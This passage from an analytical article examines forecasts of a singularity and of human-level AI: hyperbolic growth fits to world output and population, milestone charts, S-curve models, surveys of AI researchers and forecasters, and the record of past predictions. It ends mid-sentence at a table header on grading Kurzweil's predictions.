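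The economic evidence is weaker than their abstract suggests. For world output, they plotted the data with end dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060, and a power law fit well enough each time, so this test hardly narrows down the date. The more elaborate fit to the Dow gave 2053, but only after they discarded most of the solutions because their parameters were implausible. That fit also implied that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To get back on schedule from there, it would have had to grow to two and a half times that level in the next two and a half years.

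Roodman's method deals better with the unevenness of history. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019, when he puts it at $73.6 trillion. In his model, growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks push output up or down and their effects carry forward, so output doesn't follow a smooth curve. He used the model to simulate thousands of possible histories and futures.

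Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way. It gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that this never happens. These figures assume that the form of the model is correct. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the same model gives a median of 1527, a date that passed about five centuries ago without output becoming infinite.

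Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given year and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulated paths, so the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history would suggest. All four figures since 1990 were on the low side of the model's predictions. If growth doesn't pick up, the gap between the model and actual output should soon become obvious. His trend line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which requires growth of about 11 per cent a year from 2019. In the 19 years to 2019, the world economy only doubled, growing by less than 4 per cent a year.

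Roodman returned to the question in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), and the median was still 2047. This time he compared it with a conventional forecast in which growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less, because population growth will slow and poor countries will have less catching up to do. He presents his result as an outside view, which uses the long historical record to check forecasts based on the details of the present.

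The agreement between 2047 and 2052 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two studies are less independent than they look. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of world output for that period are largely estimates of population multiplied by a small, nearly constant income. The early population figures are also partly guesswork. Johansen and Sornette note that demographers generate the figures for past centuries with statistical models, which may smooth out real ups and downs.

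The date also depends on where the data stop. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fitted world output from year 1 to 1973 with a formula that divides a constant by the square of the time left until output becomes infinite, which it puts in the middle of 2005. For 2000 the formula gives about $560 trillion, roughly fifteen times the actual figure. Roodman's series runs to 2019 and gives 2047. Population data ending in 1958 gave 2026, and a plain power law fitted to population data ending in 1998 gave 2078. The methods differ, so these aren't clean comparisons, but it makes sense that the date moves later as growth slows. In the simplest equation the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate, so a population growing at 2.1 per cent has 48 years left and one growing at half that rate has 95.

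Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They argued that the slowdown fits their theory, because friction would round off the curve near the end, and 80 years is only about 4 per cent of the period they studied. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any record would fit if faster growth counts as a sign that the critical date is coming and slower growth as a sign that it has begun to take effect. A later review from Sornette's research group, *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (2014), confirmed that population grew faster than exponentially until the mid-1960s. Growth then slowed, and in the last decade of the data it was close to exponential growth of 1 per cent a year.

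### Milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

Kurzweil's best-known chart of accelerating change, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events in the history of life and technology against the time until the next event. It does not measure population or output. One version uses forecaster Theodore Modis's list of 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential.

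Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that it is actually hyperbolic. He turned each gap upside down, so that a gap of 100 years became a rate of 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the end date that gave the best fit. The result was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This implies about one milestone a century around 1829 and one a millennium around the year 29. Korotayev then did the same with a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked separately from Modis and shared none of his sources. He got nearly the same formula, with an end date of 2027. In both cases the curve accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation.

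Korotayev says he had many complaints about how the two men chose and dated their events, and took their lists seriously only when the lists produced matching equations. This striking match may come from how the events are spaced rather than from a law of evolution. Modis's list runs from 5 years ago to 10 billion years ago, a little over nine tenfold steps, with about three milestones per step. Any list spaced this way has gaps proportional to their distance from the present, which is the hyperbolic pattern. People know far more about recent centuries than about remote ages, so two authors could easily produce such lists without using the same sources, even if the real pace of change had been constant.

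Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a similar objection to Kurzweil's chart. When time is counted back from the present on logarithmic scales, the line heads for the present no matter when someone draws it. A Victorian could have plotted the railway, the telegraph and the steamship as milestones and concluded that the climax was close. This objection has less force against population curves, which don't depend on a choice of milestones. Korotayev also didn't fix the end date in advance. His fits gave the late 2020s instead of 2000, the year Modis took as the present, but a difference of less than thirty years is tiny on a chart that covers billions of years.

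The choice of events matters too. Modis combines the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests into one milestone. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them correspond closely.

The high percentage is also very weak evidence for the date. Moving the end date by twenty years hardly changes the distance to the invention of agriculture, let alone the first mammals, so the date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Panov's last rate comes from the 41 years between the information revolution, which he dates to 1950, and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. With the constant of 1.9 from his fitted formula, that point implies an end date of 1950 + 1.9 × 41, or 2028. If he had chosen an event in 2001 instead of 1991, it would imply 2047. Panov himself had used a different calculation on the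 same list, based on how quickly the gaps between milestones shrink, and got 2004.

Korotayev doesn't believe in a literal singularity in 2029 either. He thinks acceleration gives way to a long slowdown around such a date, and that the slowdown has already begun, just as population growth began to slow decades before von Foerster's doomsday. His reanalysis supports the curve behind Kurzweil's chart, but he rejects the conclusion Kurzweil draws from it.

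### S-curves and growth modes

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used, also expects a slowdown. He fits the milestones with a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, which climbs faster and faster until the halfway point and then levels off. Korotayev reports that Modis puts the fastest growth in complexity at around 2000. After that, progress would continue, but new milestones would come further and further apart. An S-curve never reaches infinity, but until the bend is clearly visible in the data, many curves with very different ceilings fit almost equally well.

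*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models AI as a series of S-curves, one for each wave of methods, fitted to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In this model, the current wave, based on deep learning, grows fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough. Counts of AI papers gave similar dates. The paper concludes that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

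Their data don't support that conclusion. They counted systems and papers but didn't measure what the systems can do, and a field could easily produce fewer notable systems while each one became far more capable. The estimated midpoint also lies just after the data end, where an S-curve fit is least reliable. Their comparison included a power law with accelerating oscillations, the type of formula that Johansen and Sornette used to find a singularity. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the S-curves scored 168.55 and the power law 168.88. A model that levels off and one that can run to infinity therefore fit the data almost equally well by this measure. The plain exponential did much worse, at 443.68.

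Johansen and Sornette report that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took a third approach, modelling world output as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. Each grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Growth is steady within each stage, and the acceleration comes from the jumps between stages. This fits fairly well with Roodman's finding that growth in the industrial revolution exceeded what earlier growth would predict.

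If another jump of that size followed, an economy that now doubles in about 19 years would double in about ten weeks, but its output still wouldn't become infinite on any date. Hanson's model is also based on only two past jumps, which is very little evidence for timing a third. When he plotted the same output data against the time left until 2050, he got a reasonably straight line, with wobbles at the transitions. The data therefore fit both a smooth run towards a singularity and a few separate revolutions, so a good fit doesn't show which is right.

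The economist William Nordhaus reasoned that if an economic singularity were near, ordinary statistics should already show signs of it, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Kendiukhov summarises the results of his tests for these signs, published in 2015, as tending to show that the singularity is not near. The tests suit the question better than a curve through ancient populations because they check whether the mechanism is operating in a modern economy. But they can only detect a change that has begun to affect the whole economy, and the data predate today's AI systems.

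### Could AI restart the feedback?

Defenders of the long-run curves have a good explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Then, in the demographic transition, people in richer societies began to have fewer children. Output kept rising but no longer led to more people, so that feedback ended. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this explains both ten thousand years of acceleration and the roughly constant growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years.

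The explanation works even if ideas get harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post by a colleague of Roodman's, points out that in the most plausible models each idea takes more effort than the last, so the number of researchers must grow exponentially just to keep growth steady. If higher output also raises the population, the number of researchers can grow faster than exponentially, and so can the economy. The same model then accounts for the historical acceleration and, once higher output no longer raises the population, for the modern lack of it.

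In *1960* (2019), Scott Alexander suggested that AI could replace the missing link by turning money into researchers, so that a richer world would build more machines to do research instead of having more children. One of Roodman's examples shows why this link matters. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which triples every input and multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up from fourfold to ninefold because higher output increases every input, including technology. If labour or technology instead grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, as in the economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, that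 can prevent the explosion.

This argument is a serious reply to the claim that falling birth rates permanently rule out explosive growth. It works only if AI systems can replace people across research and production, or at least in enough of the work that the remaining human tasks don't hold back the rest. Returns to research must also not fall too quickly, an issue studied directly in models of AI improving AI.

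But the reply leaves the date without support, because if the loop broke in the twentieth century, a curve fitted to the centuries when it worked can't show when machines will close it again. If they closed it in 2035, with the world economy growing at 3 per cent a year and following the simplest hyperbolic equation from then on, output would become infinite after 1/0.03, or 33 years, in 2068. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, the date would be 2102. If machines closed the loop in 2060 instead, both dates would be 25 years later.

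## What do surveys of researchers and forecasters say about 2050?

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers and forecasters since 2012, and the main dates they reported range from 2040 to 2061. These dates are for AGI or HLMI, meaning machines that match or beat people at work, not for a singularity. AI Impacts asked separately about runaway progress, and its respondents were divided.

### How a survey produces a year

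*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Impacts calculated the dates from its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance that HLMI will be feasible by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. The analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points to estimate that person's probability for every year, then average all respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

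This date comes from an average that may match hardly anyone's own view. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 85, 50, 15 and 5 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so the headline date is 2047, even though two of the five are fairly sure HLMI will have arrived by then and two are fairly sure it won't have.

Both the curve-fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers, so the curve usually can't pass exactly through all three of a person's answers. The curve also rises to 100 per cent eventually, so it can't represent the view of a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

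A single year also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. In the 2023 survey, respondents on average gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047, with an equal chance of arriving later or not at all.

### The main surveys

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts has since run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues cover the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

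The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting all kinds of events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the institute's latest forecast dates for AGI, from a survey in April and May 2026.

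| Survey | Respondents | What had to happen | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people working in AI | Machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 researchers | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
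| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed from 2016 to 2022. It then moved 13 years closer between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT was released, and another five years closer by the end of 2024. Researchers expected to wait 45 years for HLMI in 2016 and 18 years in 2024.

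The last two rows are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Supposing that they do agree, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of 20, 40 and 60 per cent for those years, so the overall probability reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. This is approximate, because it combines median answers to two questions, but it shows that AGI by 2050 is a little less likely than not on the experts' own numbers.

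Forecasting what a panel will agree on also differs from forecasting AGI itself, since panellists could recognise it late or announce it too early. In an earlier round, the institute asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the state of AI best matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the panel, objected.

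The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, unlike AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces. Anyone who answers both questions consistently should therefore usually put HLMI later than AGI. But the AI Impacts respondents put HLMI eight years before the panel's AGI date, or about 15 years before the plain one.

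In other respects, the institute's definition is stricter. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", while the institute requires a system that customers can buy. That system must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. These requirements could account for a few years of the difference but probably not all of it, so the two groups seem to have different expectations. The panel wasn't simply working from older information, since it answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents.

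### How wording moves the date

In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, the wording of the question moved the 50 per cent date by 69 years. The date was 2047 for respondents asked about HLMI, which concerns every *task*, and 2116 for those asked about full automation of labour, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. The gap between the two forecasts was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Portfolio reports that the forecast for full automation had moved to 2098 in the December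 2024 survey, which still leaves a gap of 56 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they identify two differences in how the questions were set up. Only the HLMI question began by telling respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on occupations, respondents also had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could easily lead respondents to give a later date, while the phrase "every task" in the HLMI question may bring to mind tasks that AI already does.

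In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the respondents' combined answers hard to believe. The answers imply that machines would be able to do everything better than people for several generations before they could do every job. For much of that time, AI would also be doing AI research better and more cheaply than people. Mowshowitz suspected that respondents were choosing not to think very hard about this.

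A smaller change to the question also had a large effect on the answers. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for probabilities. Respondents who gave years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is a blend of the two.

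This rewording shifted the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. The drop is still meaningful, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of questions in both years and the change was statistically significant among respondents who gave years. So the surveys are weaker evidence for any particular date than for the shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates.

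Forecast dates also depend on whether machines are expected to do nearly all paid work or all of it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about AI's ability to automate the tasks humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to automate 90 per cent of these tasks in 25 years, or 2043, and 99 per cent in 50 years, or 2068. The step from 90 to 99 per cent was therefore expected to take as long as reaching 90 per cent. A popular claim that machines will do "practically everything" by 2050 falls between these dates, and could be early or late depending on whether it means 90 or 99 per cent of tasks.

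### Who answers, and how much do they disagree?

Müller and Bostrom's respondents were not a representative sample of AI researchers. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 were participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the largest group in the survey. People who choose to work on AGI may well tend to expect it early, and they were also the most willing to complete the survey. Only 29 respondents came from the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

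AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting authors from leading venues whether or not they are interested in AGI, but most of them do not respond. In 2016, 21 per cent of the 1,634 authors it contacted responded. For the latest survey, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

Grace and colleagues checked for bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out that, within each group, people who find the subject exciting or alarming were more likely to take part, because nobody knows the views of those who didn't respond.

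The latest sample probably also includes too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks so too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. It is hard to say whether this makes the forecast date too early or too late. Company researchers see new systems first, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress.

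Forecasts also vary with respondents' backgrounds. In all three AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In the 2018 conference survey, people who had attended a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those from the two general conferences, and were more certain of them. The large gap by place of undergraduate study suggests that the dates don't depend only on technical knowledge.

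A larger sample does not resolve these disagreements. The margin of error around AI Impacts' average shrank in 2023, but only because more people answered, and the individual forecasts stayed as scattered as before. LEAP's forecasts are also widely scattered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 example in which LEAP's experts estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The most confident quarter put it at 81 per cent or more and the least confident quarter at 30 per cent or less.

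Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't mean someone can predict how fast investment will grow or whether governments will intervene. But superforecasters are skilled in forecasting rather than AI research, and in 2026 their forecast date for AGI was only three years earlier than the expert panel's. So the mid-century date doesn't seem to come only from AI researchers' enthusiasm for their own field.

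### What do researchers say about an intelligence explosion?

AI Impacts asked some of its respondents how likely a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In this version, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

In the 2016 survey, 29 per cent called the argument likely or quite likely. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "even chance", defined as 41 to 60 per cent. It didn't change even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer after a year of rapid progress. Most researchers therefore neither accept the argument with confidence nor dismiss it.

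Two further questions concerned timing. They asked respondents to suppose that HLMI had arrived and to say what would follow. The medians for 2023 were:

| After HLMI arrives | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of global technological progress rises dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people in all professions | 10% | 60% |

It is a mistake to cite the HLMI median as researchers' support for a singularity in 2050. If HLMI arrived in 2047, these estimates would imply a 20 per cent chance of dramatic acceleration by 2049 and an 80 per cent chance by 2077. The chance of vastly superhuman AI would be 10 per cent by 2049 and slightly over 50 per cent by 2077. A singularity date based on these estimates would therefore fall well into the second half of the century, and the researchers gave HLMI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047. Using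 the latest survey's median of 2042 moves all these dates five years earlier.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that found similar caution. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20 per cent, while superforecasters gave 8 per cent. When forecasters supposed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate was 18 per cent. Tripling the speed of progress is a much smaller change than the tenfold rise in AI Impacts' question.

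Researchers who are unsure about an intelligence explosion may still worry about it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was possible, but disagreed about when it might happen. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those from the leading companies. The sample is too small to show how common each view is, but it suggests that a survey with too few company researchers will understate belief in an explosion.

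The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to asking about a transformation on the scale of a singularity, using a scale from the American forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In 2026 experts gave AI, on average, a 35 per cent chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24 per cent chance of level 9 and an 11 per cent chance of level 10. Their average expected level had risen by only 0.2 in nine months. These experts think AI will probably be one of the most important technologies in history, but most still expect its effect to be closer to that of electricity than to that of the rise of humans.

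### Why do other forecasters give earlier dates?

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the dates are much earlier. In its July 2026 list of AGI questions, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

The Metaculus question with the 2032 date requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. The question with the 2028 date requires only simpler tests of conversation, reading, school mathematics and a video game. A machine could pass all of these tests and still be unable to run a hospital ward or repair a roof, and none of them compares the machine's cost with a worker's wage. Someone could therefore agree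 with both Metaculus dates and still expect HLMI in 2042 or later.

In an October 2026 poll, the news site Cybernews set a low bar for AGI, defining it as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the 103 researchers polled, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Two thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would within five years. Yet 52.4 per cent of the sample also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent must either expect that breakthrough very soon or think it has already happened. The poll is too small to carry much weight, but it is hard to see how a fifth of any group of researchers could say that HLMI already exists.

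Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* shows how much one forecaster's date can depend on the event being forecast. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He then estimates separately how long it will take before AI *actually does* half of those jobs, given the need for regulation, training and ordinary business decisions, and gives a 50 per cent chance that this will take less than ten years. He could therefore answer "2034" to a question about ability and "the mid-2040s" to a question about jobs.

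Definitions can't explain all of the gap, though. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of a race to build superhuman AI, in April 2025. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, about how to avoid disaster. It describes both as strategic scenarios, not predictions. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the group thinks AI companies will probably build systems smarter than people within one to ten years, so between 2027 and 2036. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the probability of AGI by 2039, three years after the end of that range, at only about 20 per cent, even though the institute's definition doesn't include physical work.

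That difference comes largely from what each group assumes about AI research. A forecaster who expects AI systems to take over this research and speed it up can predict superhuman systems within a few years without assuming any breakthrough by people. One who expects progress to continue at its present pace, or to slow as spending reaches its limits, predicts a later date from the same evidence. Alexander calls this speed-up one of the biggest gaps in his own forecast. He thinks the AI Futures Project has done some of the best work on modelling it, but notes that even its members have little confidence in the results.

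## How well have forecasts of machine intelligence done so far?

People have been predicting when humanlike machines would arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The best-known early forecasts overestimated how quickly machines would improve. Since about 2020, forecasters have also underestimated how well AI would do on several difficult tests.

### Dates that have already passed

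Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI, made the most quoted of the failed forecasts. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many old forecasts and read them in context, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines were still far from having that ability in either year.

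In the same passage, Simon expected people to go on working in the jobs where they had a comparative advantage, meaning those where machines would outdo them by the least. His examples included work in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have had human-level machines in mind. But people can have a comparative advantage even when machines do everything better, so the passage doesn't much soften his forecast of what machines could do.

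I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, changed his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he expected one in 1994, give or take ten years. That last range ended in 2004, more than twenty years ago.

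Later accounts have exaggerated some of the early optimism. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found errors in the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of opinion at the time. It found that 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later still. Well over half therefore expected them by 2022, but few were as hopeful as Simon.

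Researchers became more cautious during the 1970s. A later search for forecasts of human-level AI found only three published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec, who later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold.

### Is it always twenty years away?

Sceptics often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this claim using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with humanlike mental abilities.

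The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If the predictor gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and if the predictor gave a range, he used its midpoint. For a group of experts, he used the median. If someone predicted a date only for a superhuman machine, or for one slightly below human level, he used that date without correcting it. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

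The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but many put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (34 per cent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). One popular explanation is that predicting a wait of about twenty years makes a researcher's work seem important, and nobody can prove the date wrong during that researcher's career.

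Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They were more troubled by 15 predictions that had already failed, because the waits they predicted looked much like those in the other predictions. However, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it allowed less than 22 years, so the failed group was bound to contain mostly short waits.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. The "experts" were people who relied on expert authority, either their own or someone else's, and the "non-experts" were everyone else. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in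 both groups. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what people worked on. The first two columns below are his. The last comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data, and gives the median year by which people's statements implied AI was more likely than not.

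| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it about 18 years sooner than other AI researchers, although the last column is based on only 41 predictions.

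AI Impacts cut the dataset from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries. The six predictions made before 1980 all put machine intelligence less than 30 years away, which was the median for the dataset. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only once in 64 times, so the early researchers probably were unusually optimistic. Otherwise, people put it about as far away after 2000 as they did before, which fits the joke that it always stays the same number of years away. Public predictions also tended to be about a decade earlier than survey answers from similar people, probably because people who expect machine intelligence soon are keener to announce it.

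None of this describes AI researchers in general. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 predictions came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The large surveys since then don't fit the joke either. The expected wait for HLMI was 45 years in 2016, which a habit of saying "twenty years" can't explain, although the latest figure, 18 years, falls within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster.

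### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She noticed that each expected this to happen around the time they turned 70. In 2007 Kevin Kelly turned her observation into the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this law, people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before it would be too late to save them from death. If the law held for AI, a cluster of forecasts around 2050 might reflect the forecasters' ages more than the likely progress of machines.

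Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they studied. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts also tested whether people expect AI near the end of their own lives, by comparing predictors' ages with their predicted waits. If they did, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, giving a strong negative correlation between age and predicted wait. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

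These tests don't rule out the weaker claim that most people expect to live to see human-level AI. But anyone under about sixty who predicts it in twenty years expects that too, whether or not they fear death. Maes was also looking at predictions of mind copying, where the personal motive is much stronger than for AI in general.

### Who should grade Kurzweil?

Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than almost anyone else in this debate. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

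In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers did the same on another website. Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

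| Predictions for | Graded by | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
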